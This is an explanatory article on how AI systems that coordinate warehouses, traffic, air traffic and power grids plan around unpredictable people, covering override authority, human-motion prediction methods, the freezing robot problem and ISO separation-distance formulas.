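# How AI systems that coordinate shared infrastructure should treat unpredictable people

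## What coordinating systems control, and why people in them are hard to predict

Coordinating systems are programs that assign routes, times, power or space to the users of shared infrastructure. They give warehouse robots their paths, propose departure times for flights, set traffic signals, or call up electricity when demand exceeds supply. People act in the same places, but the software does not control them. They make mistakes, improvise, refuse instructions, and sometimes know things that are not in its data. Designers therefore have to decide how much leeway a system's plans give people, and when a person's choice overrides the plan.

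Suppose a fleet controller has planned paths for 200 warehouse robots when a worker steps into an aisle to pick up a fallen toy. Every path through that aisle is now wrong. The robots due there in the next few seconds have to stop, those behind them have to wait or go round, and the detours cut across paths planned for other aisles. Fortune (2019) described this job at an Amazon warehouse in Connecticut, where Amanda Taillon entered the fenced area in which half-ton robots carry shelves. She wore a belt that signalled the nearest robots to stop and the others to slow down or change route. Amazon's robotics vice president, Brad Porter, told TechCrunch that workers used to mark out the grid cells where they would be working, and the traffic planner routed robots around them. With the wearable device, the robots can detect a person from farther away and avoid places that nobody marked beforehand.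 This lets workers move more freely but gives the planner less advance notice, though it still gets some. For example, a technician quoted in Amazon's own account switched on an "access path" on his vest before he walked out.

AI now helps coordinate air traffic, road traffic, warehouses and power grids. The US Federal Aviation Administration is extending SMART, a tool that forecasts congestion and recommends schedule changes, to all 22 en route control centers (Ryan, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, 2026). Google's Green Light recommends signal timings in about 20 cities (Daily Hive, *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program*, 2026). Waymo runs driverless taxis in 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026) and provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September alone (Hubbard, *Waymo's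 California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). Amazon uses a model called DeepFleet to coordinate robots across a network of more than 300 sites and a million machines, and says it cuts the fleet's travel time by 10%. In the Swiss power grid, software chooses and activates the reserve power that keeps supply and demand in balance (Steiner, *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*).

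### Four roles

A human agent here is any person whose actions affect the infrastructure but whom the system does not control. Most have one of four roles. An operator supervises the system, usually from a control room. A participant, such as Taillon or a cyclist next to a driverless taxi, shares the space with the system. A customer owns a device that the system adjusts, such as a thermostat that a utility turns down when power is short. An official, such as a police officer directing traffic, may give the system orders.

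Designers can ask much more of some of these people than of others. An employer can train an operator and write procedures for her. It can also train a warehouse worker, but nobody trains the cyclist, who never agreed to take part. The customer did agree, perhaps years ago, but is probably not thinking about it when the system adjusts the thermostat. The officer's authority comes from the law, and he may know nothing about how the vehicle in front of him works.

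Real decisions involve people in different roles. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, studied power grids, railways and air traffic together with the companies that run them. Dividing a piece of airspace into sectors involves controllers, maintenance teams, airlines, airports, the European network manager and national air forces, although one supervisor or controller typically makes the final decision. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, add a regulatory officer who checks decisions against set standards. One person can also hold two roles. Taillon is a participant while she walks among the robots, but her belt lets her stop them as an operator could.

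### Four sources of surprising behaviour

Coordinating software detects only that something has departed from the plan, such as a worker in the wrong aisle or a box of the wrong size. The reasons matter because they call for different responses. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, tells employers that human failure is not random and that understanding its causes helps them develop better controls. It divides failures into errors, which are unintended, and violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule. That division is too narrow for a coordinating system, since people also leave the plan without failing at anything. They may have better information than the planner or want something else.

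Error is the simplest case, as when an operator means to move a switch down but moves it up. *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, guidance from the Irish regulator HSA, classes this as a slip, which happens on routine tasks when attention wanders. One of its remedies is better design, such as a standard layout for controls. Arguing with the operator would not help, because she already agrees with the plan. A system that receives a mistaken order like this should make it easy to notice and undo.

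People sometimes depart from a system's instructions because they know something it doesn't. At the Chinese retailer Alibaba, an algorithm prescribes which items go into which box and in what sequence, and *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (2021) found that packers departed from it for 5.8% of packages. Some of these were "information deviations", in which the worker knew more than the algorithm and had a better solution, and others were "complexity deviations", which came from workers' aversion to complicated instructions. Overall, the departures made packing slower, so the packers' judgment was not reliably better than the algorithm's. But stopping every departure would also have stopped the good ones. The researchers instead changed the algorithm to plan for departures and tested the new version on randomly assigned orders. For the packages it targeted, the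 rate at which packers switched to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. This was a useful gain, though about four fifths of the switching remained.

When people's aims differ from the system's, more data will not reconcile them. TenneT, the Dutch transmission grid operator, has a tool that searches for ways to reconnect substations so that no power line overloads. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues report in *GridOptions Tool* that operators prefer the simplest arrangement, in which all the switches joining the busbars stay closed throughout the day, whenever it is feasible. They prefer it because each extra switching action makes the grid more complicated to run, but the preference would look irrational in a model that included only line loads. The developers therefore added simplicity to the tool's objectives alongside line loads, and the tool offers some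 20 to 30 plans for a day, with different trade-offs, from which the operator chooses. On one day that the developers show, the preferred arrangement would have left the grid overloaded for many hours if a single component had failed, and an operator can see that risk before choosing a plan.

The last source of unpredictability is deliberate refusal, for which the evidence is thinner. According to a newsletter item, Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, managers have been bypassing software that assigns staff to tasks. An Amazon planning document quoted there says "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026." Amazon called the premise of the story wrong and said it was piloting the tools at a small number of US sites to give managers better information. Managers complained that the software pulled workers away from urgent areas, and one asked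 whether it understood that a tall, heavy man and a small woman of 67 are not equally suited to the same job. This counts as refusal because the managers understood the instructions and rejected them, partly because of information the software lacked. Enforcement would secure compliance, meaning that people follow the system's instructions, but it would also suppress their objections. Someone with authority needs to hear the reason for a refusal and decide whether the instruction should stand.

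The four sources overlap, so a single act can come from two of them. A system may be able to tell good departures from bad ones to some degree, even when it cannot see the motive. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) studied cases in which employees of a large European online retailer replaced prices set by an algorithm, using two field experiments with around 700,000 products. Some interventions improved the firm's results and others harmed them, and the researchers could predict which, so the firm could keep the experts' useful corrections and block the rest. This is easier to learn in pricing, where a bad price loses some money and leaves a clean record, and the firm has one measure of success. In a warehouse aisle or at a road junction, there are fewer comparable cases and wrong guesses are harder to tolerate.

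### Who overrides whom

An override is an action that replaces another party's decision. People can override systems and systems can override people, though discussions of "human override" tend to leave out the second. Both happen within a minute or so in a case from HPOG, an oil and gas industry group concerned with human performance. A tanker driver expects to load 4,500 litres into a compartment, but the overfill protection overrides him and stops the flow at 3,400. He checked the sight glasses beforehand and saw no leftover fuel, so he suspects a faulty probe. He may now override the protection without checking further. If the probe is faulty, he is acting on information the system lacks, but if he misread a glass, he will spill fuel.

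Overriding a person is easiest to defend when time is very short and there is no doubt about what the person wants. The US Air Force has fitted fighter aircraft with a system that takes over flight control when it detects an imminent collision with the ground. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) says that the system has been credited with saving several lives but may make pilots complacent. Still, no pilot in that position wants to crash. The thermostat override is harder to defend because the customer wants a cool room, the utility wants less demand, and the override settles the conflict in the utility's favour. Blocking a person's attempt to override the system belongs in the same category, even if the designers call it enforcement or quality control.

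How often either kind of override arises depends on the level of automation, which the National Academies define as the amount of control or authority that people grant to an AI system for a given task. An advisory system recommends actions and leaves a person to take them. Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025) describes one such system, Green Light, which proposes signal timings that city engineers put into effect. A supervised system acts, but a person must approve or can step in. Mussi and colleagues give the example of "management by consent", where the software carries out a new division of airspace once a human has agreed to it. A fully automatic system decides and acts, and people revise the results afterwards or adjust its settings. The level can differ between tasks within one system, so a warehouse controller can be fully automatic towards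 its robots while having no authority over the woman with the belt.

Swissgrid, the Swiss transmission operator, moved from the first level to the last. Its tool for choosing reserve power began as advice, but control-room staff with decades of experience saw no reason why a machine should do the job better. They hardly used it, partly because it took so much time. Swissgrid brought in interns to raise the usage rate. Then, between January and May 2025, it turned the tool into an autopilot that activates reserve power without waiting for approval, while operators keep an overview and regularly check the results. Steiner, who works in communications at Swissgrid, presents this as a success, and it may well be one. The change also ended non-compliance by removing the operators' choice of whether to follow the tool's advice.

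At higher levels of automation, the unpredictability shifts to the operator who must take over when something breaks. The National Academies review decades of research and describe a "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves results when all is well but makes people more dependent on it, so performance can be worse when it fails. The more reliable the automation, the less likely the people overseeing it are to notice trouble and be able to take control. One partial remedy is to let the operator choose the level of automation from moment to moment. In the few studies that compare this with letting the system choose, workload and task performance have generally been better when the operator chooses, although an operator in an emergency may be too busy to change the setting.

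### Efficiency and personal autonomy

Planners who assume that everyone will comply can pack robots, aircraft or power flows close together, but their plans fail easily when someone does not comply. Allowing for anything a person might do is safer but slow, because it keeps so much space and time free that little gets moved. HPOG's guidance on managing human failures warns against assuming that people will always follow procedures, and even occasional departures can disrupt a long plan. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* reports that people departed from the prescription for 5.8% of packages. If those departures were independent of each other, a plan that needed twelve consecutive packages to go exactly as prescribed would succeed about half the time (0.942 to the twelfth power is 0.49). This hardly matters in packing, where one oversized box does not affect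 the next, but it does matter when each step relies on the one before, as when 200 robots share a few aisles.

A safety margin is the distance, time or spare capacity that a planner keeps free in case someone does something unexpected. For equipment, grid engineers have a settled convention that the network must usually stay within its limits after the loss of any one component. Human behaviour is harder to divide into single failures like this, because a person can do any number of things, whereas a line is either in or out of service. Mussi and colleagues describe two trade-offs in air traffic. One is between safety and capacity, since more aircraft in a sector put more strain on the controller. The other is between flexibility and predictability, since every rerouting that helps now makes the rest of the network harder to plan.

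Another way to make a tight plan safe is to limit what people may do, for example with a fence around the robots or software that rejects a manager's changes. Such limits take away some of people's personal autonomy, their ability to decide and act for themselves. Sometimes that is plainly worth it, and few warehouse workers would want the fence gone. But the loss is easy to overlook, because a figure such as DeepFleet's 10% reflects the delay to robots when a worker walks in, but not workers' loss of autonomy.

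## Predicting people who do not follow the plan

The safety margin a system needs depends on how well it can predict the people around it, and ranges from a narrow gap when the forecast is precise to whole aisles or lanes when it is vague. Most forecasting methods use a person's position and recent movements to predict where she might be a few seconds later. These methods make different assumptions about her, so they fail in different situations.

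Suppose a driverless taxi is approaching a pedestrian at the kerb of a wide road, and she may wait, walk along the pavement or step into the road. If she steps out, she walks at up to 1.42 metres per second, a typical walking speed, in any direction within 45 degrees of straight across. Two seconds later she is somewhere in a quarter-circle with a radius of 2.84 metres, which covers 6.3 square metres of road. The taxi must keep out of that area at that moment if the chance of her stepping out is above 1%. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses the same 1% limit for the risk of collision between a small drone and a person walking nearby.

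### Noisily rational choice

A noisily rational person chooses better options more often than worse ones, with random error. To model her this way, designers need a list of the actions open to her and a score, Q(a), for how well each action serves her aims. The probability of action a is then

P(a) = exp(Q(a)/β) / Σ exp(Q(a′)/β)

where the sum runs over all the actions on the list. The parameter β sets the amount of error. When β is close to zero, she almost always picks the action with the highest score, and when β is very large, she picks more or less at random. (Fisac and colleagues multiply by β instead of dividing by it, so their values appear here inverted.) With made-up scores for the pedestrian, the formula gives these probabilities:

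| Action | Q | Probability at β = 0.5 | Probability at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 | 87.9% | 54.7% |
| Walk along the pavement | 2 | 11.9% | 33.1% |
| Step into the road | 0 | 0.2% | 12.2% |

At β = 0.5 the taxi can ignore the possibility that she steps out, and at β = 2 it has to avoid all 6.3 square metres. The change happens at a β of about 0.68. A designer who picks β without data is therefore deciding how much room the pedestrian gets.

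The model predicts badly when Q leaves out something she cares about. If her bus is pulling in across the road, the correct score for stepping out might be 4 instead of 0, and its probability at β = 0.5 would be 87%. A larger β would have made the error somewhat smaller, but only by making all the actions on the list closer to equally likely, including those she has no reason to take.

Drivers' choices also depend on each other. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) uses a two-player version of the model, in which each driver's noisy choice takes the other's likely choice into account. The researchers extracted 7,636 lane changes from recordings published by Waymo. A clustering algorithm classified the behaviour of the driver changing lanes, and of the driver behind in the target lane, as cooperative or uncooperative. The model then predicted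 this behaviour from speeds and other conditions just before the manoeuvre. Drivers changing lanes faced a social dilemma in about 4% of events, and drivers behind in about 11%. In such a dilemma, cooperating is safer for everyone but lets the other driver take advantage. These figures suggest that real conflicts of interest are fairly uncommon, but the researchers warn of inaccuracies in the recordings and present the study mainly as a method.

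### Learning from recorded behaviour

Developers can train a model on recordings of what people did instead of writing down the scores. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest method, behaviour cloning. Each training example pairs a situation with the action a person took in it. Training adjusts the model to minimise the average difference between its predicted actions and the recorded ones.

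Rare behavior has little influence on that average, and it may be missing from the data. Suppose one pedestrian in a hundred steps out in front of a car. A set of 300 recordings would still contain no such case about 5% of the time. A model trained on that set would give stepping out a probability near zero, so the taxi would not avoid any part of the road.

Another problem is that models predicting a single position are often trained to minimise squared error, which makes the mean the best forecast. If nine pedestrians in ten stay at the kerb and the tenth walks 2.84 metres into the road, the mean is about 28 centimetres into the road, where none of them will be. Models that return several possible paths, each with a probability, avoid this, but they still need examples of every path.

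Elaborate learned models do not always predict people's movements better than crude ones. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of predicting where people would walk near a robot. In Michigan and Toulouse, 80 people worked in pairs, building block towers in a square workspace 3.5 metres across while a robot drove between the same tables. Forecasts from a neural network trained on recordings of pedestrians were off by an average of 1.20 metres in Michigan and 1.09 metres in Toulouse. Assuming that people would keep walking at the same speed in the same direction gave average errors of 1.15 and 0.93 metres. The researchers had not adapted the network to such a cramped space, so the results show how well it transfers to a new setting rather than the best it could do.

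They also found that a lower average forecast error did not make the robot or the people more productive. Two forecasts can be wrong by the same distance but have different consequences. For example, if a forecast underestimates how fast someone is walking, the robot may try to pass in front of her and end up blocking her way.

### Forecasts that widen when they fail

A system can also check its model against what the person does. Fisac and colleagues treat β as a measure of how well the model describes this person at this moment. Their software keeps about ten candidate values of β, each with its own probability. After every move, it multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability that candidate had given to the move, then rescales the results to add up to one. Moves that were improbable under the model shift weight towards smaller values of β, which spreads out the forecast.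 The person may still be acting rationally, for example by walking around spilled coffee that is missing from the drone's map.

Suppose that when the pedestrian is at the kerb, the software assigns a 95% probability to β being 0.5 and 5% to it being 2. The chance that she steps out is 0.8%, low enough for the taxi to ignore. She then turns and walks along the pavement, which is nearly three times as likely at β = 2 as at β = 0.5. The probability that β is 2 rises to 13%, the chance that she steps out rises to 1.8%, and the taxi has to avoid the 6.3 square metres. If she had waited instead, the chance of her stepping out would have fallen to 0.6%.

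To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated drone. They compared updating β with fixing it at 0.1 or 20. When people walked straight to a goal in the software's model, all three versions did about equally well. When people walked around an obstacle missing from the map, the updating version almost always kept a safe distance, and it stayed farther from people and arrived sooner than either fixed version. When people headed for a goal missing from the model, the distances were similar, but updating saved several seconds. The extra caution did not slow the drone in these tests, but each test involved only one person, and the recorded people could not react to the drone.

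The calculation has to be fast, because a walker and a robot heading towards each other can get 24 centimetres closer in a tenth of a second. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) simulate 8,192 possible futures in parallel, each with its own goal and β, and can refresh the forecast for one person 125 times a second. With five people in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres, they refreshed the forecasts 11 times a second.

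The robot was too cautious when several people were nearby, because the forecasts covered most of the free floor. The researchers responded by ruling out fast movement by anyone the camera showed standing still. That may be acceptable for a robot with a top speed of 1.1 metres per second. It would be dangerous at a kerb, because the forecast would leave out a quick step into the road until the pedestrian had begun to take it. Near-misses happened even in the room, and Lu and colleagues attributed them to tracking errors and to people not behaving as the model assumed.

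All this works only if the probabilities are right. A forecast is calibrated if events it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) reports that planners succeeded more often with better-calibrated forecasts, but that a lower average error did not necessarily help. In *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026), a planner using overconfident forecasts estimated the average risk at below 0.1%, but the robot still had collisions. When the forecasts of pedestrians were underconfident and the estimate of the robot's own position was overconfident, the robot became extremely cautious. Widening every forecast is therefore not a reliable way to make a robot safe.

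In conformal prediction, developers measure how far earlier forecasts missed, then draw a region just large enough to have contained the person in, say, 99% of cases. Suppose the forecast is that the pedestrian will stay where she is, and 99% of people with this forecast were within a metre of where they had been standing two seconds later. The taxi then has to avoid a half-circle of road with a one-metre radius, which is about 1.6 square metres. This assumes that she resembles the people in the earlier cases.

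The 99% also applies to a single moment, but a taxi's path contains many. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that the total risk is at most the sum of the risks at each moment. If the planner checks a two-second path at 20 moments and accepts a 1% risk at each, the total could be as high as 20%. Fisac and colleagues instead use the highest risk at any one moment, which here would be 1%. They concede that this is optimistic and rely on constant replanning to correct for it. The true figure lies between the two, so a claim that a path is "99% safe" means little unless the planner's designers say which calculation they used.

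### Assuming only physical limits

A worst-case reachable set contains every place a person could physically reach in a given time. The calculation uses only the person's position and top speed, so a wrong guess about intentions cannot invalidate it. At walking speed, the pedestrian could be anywhere in a half-circle covering 12.7 square metres of road, twice the area for stepping out. But walking speed is not a physical limit. If she can run at 4 metres per second, the half-circle has a radius of 8 metres and an area of about 100 square metres after two seconds, and an area of about 400 square metres after four.

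The guarantee fails if she moves faster than the designers assumed, perhaps because she is on a bicycle. If they assume a speed high enough to rule this out, hardly any road is left for vehicles. Even at an assumed speed of 4 metres per second, pedestrians spaced eight metres apart along the kerb would close a six-metre-wide street, though most of them may only be waiting for a bus.

Fisac and colleagues use worst-case analysis for the drone and probabilities for the person. They calculate the farthest that wind and the drone's dynamics could push it off its planned path, and add that distance to the margin. This is sensible because engineers know much more about the limits of their own machine than about where someone will walk.

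### The freezing robot problem

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes how such areas fill the available space once the surroundings are complicated enough. The planner then classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

Better prediction would shrink the area around each person, but Trautman (2013) argues in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that even perfect prediction would not be enough. A planner that has everyone's exact future path but treats those paths as fixed must fit the robot into whatever space is left, and each additional person leaves less. In a dense enough crowd, there is no path. Even in a sparse crowd, a few people walking shoulder to shoulder can force the robot to go around them when they would have let it through.

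Trautman's reply is that the paths are not fixed, because people make room for each other. His planner forecasts all the paths jointly and treats the robot as one more member of the crowd. It begins with a separate forecast for each person, then multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor that penalises closeness:

1 − α exp(−d²/2h²)

Here d is the distance between two members of the crowd, α sets the strength of the penalty and h sets its range. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 where two paths meet and close to 1 where they are far apart. In the most probable combination of paths, everyone bends their path a little, and the robot follows its own part. Trautman considered assuming that people would give way to whatever the robot did, but rejected this because it would make the robot aggressive and possibly dangerous.

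He tested the planner at lunchtime in a dining hall at Caltech. A robot with a top speed of 0.3 metres per second had to travel six metres among diners who had no instructions beyond a warning sign. Trautman followed the robot and stopped it whenever a collision seemed imminent. He had to stop it in 63% of 126 runs with a planner that forecast each person separately, and in 19% of 108 runs with the joint planner. With separate forecasts, the robot often crept along the walls, where its steering was too imprecise to avoid hitting them. A third planner, which drove straight ahead at whatever speed seemed safe, made no progress in crowds of more than 0.55 people per square metre.

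The gap between 63% and 19% somewhat overstates the joint planner's advantage, because more of its runs took place in thin crowds. Its results imply a rate of about 32% if it had faced the same mix of crowd densities as the other planner, which is still only about half of the other planner's 63%. Trautman also designed the joint planner and judged its runs himself. Neither planner was safe above 0.8 people per square metre.

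Trautman argues that when a person doesn't make room, observation eventually outweighs the assumption that she will. As the robot gets closer and she keeps coming, its forecast changes and it goes around her. That is plausible for a machine that can stop almost at once. But a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres every second and needs roughly another 14 to stop under firm braking, so a forecast that changes one second late may leave it too little room to stop.

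Stratton and colleagues measured how much the robot and the people each did to avoid collisions. A positive score means moving out of the other's way, zero means making no adjustment, and a negative score means moving further into the other's path. In Toulouse the robot scored 0.18 and the people 0.02. In Michigan the robot scored 0.03 and the people −0.04, so on average the people moved slightly further into the robot's path. The behaviour in Michigan hurt the forecasts of a planner that assumed the robot and people would share the work of avoiding collisions equally. Its average error there was 1.51 metres, worse than if it had assumed that everyone would stand still (1.44). In Toulouse its forecasts were among the best, with an average error of 0.95 metres.

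The robot in Michigan weighed 24.5 kg and the one in Toulouse 227 kg. The researchers suspect that people found the small robot easier to ignore, although they cannot separate the effect of size from that of other differences between the sites. If they are right, some apparent cooperation is people getting out of the way of a heavy robot, which gains part of its efficiency by inconveniencing them. At both sites, people moved faster when the robot took longer paths. The robot reached the most goals when its planner ignored people.

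*AToM* (2025) includes a harder test, in which a simulated robot and person meet at a doorway. One predictor was a social-force model, which treats people as particles that repel each other. In 7 of 15 rounds, when the person was moving fast or meant to go through first, the model mispredicted her movement and the robot collided with her. The paper's own predictor, which adapts to the person from round to round, let the robot wait for her when necessary.

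A planner can also try to avoid relying on people to make way. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where pedestrians are going, marks the zone where the robot might freeze or get in their way, and steers the robot around it. The paper reports over 80% less freezing in challenging scenarios. The robot makes the detour instead of the people, so this works only if the robot has another route.

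### Planning with uncertain intentions

A vehicle often has to act before another driver's intention is clear. In *Uncertainty-Aware Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving in Mixed Traffic Environment*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) train vehicles to account for this uncertainty. Their software gives each nearby human driver a probability for each of five actions: keeping the same speed, accelerating, slowing down, or changing lanes to the left or right. It measures the uncertainty about each driver by entropy, which is 0 when one action is certain and 1.61 when all five are equally likely. It then averages the entropy across drivers, giving closer ones more weight. This average, ε, sets how far the true probabilities might be from the forecast. In training, the software values each situation by the worst expected outcome within that distance.

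Suppose that overtaking is worth 10 points if the driver ahead stays in her lane and −100 if she pulls out, while hanging back is worth 2 points either way. If the forecast gives a 5% chance that she pulls out, overtaking has an expected value of 4.5 and is the better choice. With ε = 0.1, the software has to allow for a 15% chance. The expected value of overtaking falls to −6.5, so the vehicle hangs back.

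Two sets of probabilities can differ by at most 1 on this measure, so once ε reaches 1 the forecast no longer rules anything out, and the vehicle plans for the worst combination of actions. Under the published formulas, a little uncertainty is enough to push ε past 1. If the only driver nearby has a 60% chance of keeping her speed and a 10% chance of each other action, ε is 1.23.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method in a traffic simulator with aggressive, normal and cautious human drivers. On a two-lane road, their vehicles completed every run without a collision, compared with 94% and 91% for two learned planners that treat predicted intentions as certain. They also finished sooner, in 38.4 steps against 53.3 and 62.5. A rule-based controller matched them on both measures, though its acceleration varied almost four times as much. When the researchers kept the predictions but removed the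 allowance for uncertainty, the predictions still made the vehicles faster, but fewer of them arrived safely.

Caution did slow the vehicles when 60% of the human drivers were aggressive. On a three-lane road, the vehicles took 20.9 steps, compared with 19.5 for the rule-based controller and 18.2 for a learned planner without intention forecasts, although their ride was much smoother. All the simulated drivers follow the same car-following equations, with different minimum gaps and amounts of randomness. The tests therefore include careless driving, but no drivers who wave the vehicle through or stop in the lane to let out a passenger.

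## Keeping a safe distance from people, and what it costs: warehouses

In a warehouse, a fleet manager plans the routes of all the robots, so it can move any of them to make room for a person, whereas a driverless taxi has to fit in among drivers it does not control. The effect of a safety margin is also easier to measure in a warehouse than on a road, because robots that lose time keeping their distance make fewer deliveries, which are easy to count.

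### Planning routes for the robots

A fleet manager divides the floor into cells and gives each robot a list of cells with the times to enter and leave each one. Two robots may not occupy the same cell at once, and they may not swap neighbouring cells, since they would meet head-on. Finding the best plan for even a few dozen robots generally takes too long, so planners use a good one instead.

A common method is to plan one robot's route at a time. *Context-Aware Route Planning for Automated Warehouses* (Hvězda, Rybecký and colleagues, 2018) builds on a version in which every cell has a timetable of reservations. Suppose one robot has reserved a junction from second 12 to second 14, and another would reach it at second 13. The planner searches for the second robot's fastest route through the gaps in the timetables, which may mean waiting one cell back or taking another aisle.

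When routes are planned one robot at a time, the first robots get direct routes and later ones have to fit around them. Sometimes the last robot has no route at all. Hvězda and colleagues replan each new robot together with the few robots whose routes run closest to it, trying every planning order. In their simulation, adding the hundredth robot took 7.6 milliseconds with a group of four, which has 24 possible orders, and 76 milliseconds with a group of six, which has 720. The resulting plans needed fewer moves in total than plans made in a single random order, but they rely on every robot keeping to its timetable.

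### When a worker steps into an aisle

The nearest robot's own sensors stop it without waiting for the fleet manager. It then misses its later reservations, and the robots behind it cannot pass. Suppose a robot enters a narrow aisle every five seconds, and a worker stands in the aisle for one minute. By the time she leaves, twelve robots are waiting. If they can then set off at three-second intervals while others keep arriving, the queue takes another 90 seconds to clear. In all, 30 robots are delayed, by a combined 15 minutes. If traffic is a quarter heavier, with a robot entering every four seconds, the total delay doubles to 30 minutes.

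Sending robots around the aisle shortens the queue, but the new plan has to be ready almost immediately. *CARVS* (Li, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) gives its planner one second. If the planner hasn't found a plan by then, every robot stands still for the next second, because the software can't quickly determine which ones could safely continue. A worker in one aisle can therefore stop robots at the other end of the building.

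### Keeping people out

The simplest way to avoid these delays is to keep people off the robots' floor. ISO 3691-4, the international standard for driverless trucks (ISO, 2023), defines a confined zone as an enclosure intended to keep everyone out, and a restricted zone as one intended to keep out unauthorised people. According to Pilz, which sells safety equipment, the standard lets trucks drive faster in restricted zones if there is a detailed hazard assessment and extra protective measures. Heuer, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *Conflict Mitigation in Shared Environments using Flow-Aware Multi-Agent Path Finding* that robot fleets typically work in controlled environments, isolated from people.

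People still have to enter a closed floor when a robot breaks down or goods fall off a shelf. In *Human Intention Recognition for Human Aware Planning in Integrated Warehouse Systems*, Petković, Hvězda and colleagues (2020) say that such interventions are frequent even in fully automated warehouses, and that badly planned ones can interrupt the whole operation. Amazon addresses this with a signalling belt that lets a trained worker enter the otherwise closed space.

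### Slowing and stopping near people

Where people and robots do share a space, designers need to know how close a moving robot may come to a person. For robot arms, the usual calculation comes from a technical specification called ISO/TS 15066. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out its terms:

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z

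The person approaches at speed v_h during the robot's reaction time T_r and its stopping time T_s. The robot keeps moving at speed v_r until it reacts, then covers the stopping distance S_s while braking. C allows for how far a hand could reach in before the sensors detect it, and Z allows for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

Take a person walking at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1.5. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.5, over a distance of 0.4 metres. With 0.2 metres for the allowances, the required separation is

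1.6 × (0.1 + 0.5) + 1.5 × 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.71 metres.

More than half of this separation (0.96 metres) comes from the person's own movement. A robot that brakes equally hard from twice the speed takes twice as long to stop and travels four times as far. At 3 metres per second the required separation rises to 3.86 metres, and a circle of that radius covers about five times as much floor. At half the original speed, 0.94 metres is enough.

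The result also depends on how fast the designers assume people move. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) takes its speeds from another standard, ISO 13855, which uses 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 for reaching with a hand or arm. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumed only 0.8 because its workspace was small, which shortened the margin by 18 centimetres. Like the reachable sets used for pedestrians, the margin fails if someone moves faster than assumed. If a person ran at the example robot at 4 metres per second, the margin would have to be 3.15 metres.

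Robot arms and mobile robots fall under different rules. ISO (2025) moved most of ISO/TS 15066 into ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot installations, where a binding annex now covers the separation distance. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, note that the 2011 edition listed keeping a separation distance as a method of protection but gave no instructions for implementing it. The installer must now also tell the user how many people the system allows for and its stopping distances. But the standard does not cover the driving of robots mounted on driverless trucks or other mobile platforms.

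ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks, including the autonomous mobile robots common in warehouses. According to a summary by ANSI, the American standards institute, the brakes should be able to stop the truck within the range at which it detects people. The example robot would need a range of at least 0.55 metres if the person stands still (0.15 while it reacts and 0.4 while it brakes). The other 1.16 metres in the 1.71-metre calculation come from her walking towards it and from the allowances. The calculation illustrates what a warehouse robot's margin has to account for, but its formula comes from the rules for robot arms.

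Robots usually slow down before they have to stop. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes an arm that stops when a person enters its protective field, which is surrounded by a larger warning field. In the warning field, the arm's speed is proportional to the person's distance from the protective field. With boundaries at 1.71 and 3.71 metres, for example, the arm would move at half speed when the person was 2.71 metres away. But at half speed it needs a separation of only 0.94 metres, so a fixed protective field will often stop a slow robot too early.

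*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a system that recalculates the safe distance between a robot arm and people ten times a second. The stop zone is a set of spheres around the parts of the arm, which grow as the arm speeds up and shrink as it slows. Safety interventions made production take 11% longer, a smaller delay than under a conventional rule that sets speed by distance. In a warehouse the delay could be longer, because a stopped mobile robot also holds up the robots behind it.

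### Forecasting where workers will walk

A planner can also try to keep robots away from people before anyone has to stop. Heuer and colleagues use past recordings to work out which way people usually walk through each cell and how fast. Their planner adds a penalty to every robot move, which is highest where many people walk and the robot would be going against them. The penalty at most doubles a move's weight in the plan, so in the best plan under these penalties the robots' combined distance is at most twice the shortest possible.

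On a map of connected rooms with 200 robots, this cut conflicts with simulated people by 55%, from 23.5 to 10.5 per time step. A conflict means that a robot and a person come within 60 centimetres of each other. The robots completed slightly more tasks, but average planning time rose from 1.7 to 3.2 seconds. The planner also reduced conflicts in a replay of a day's recorded movement in a shopping mall, with 40 simulated robots added. But the recorded shoppers could not react to the robots, and the conflicts did not slow the robots down. The results therefore show that the detours did little to reduce throughput, but not how much time the robots would have saved by stopping less often.

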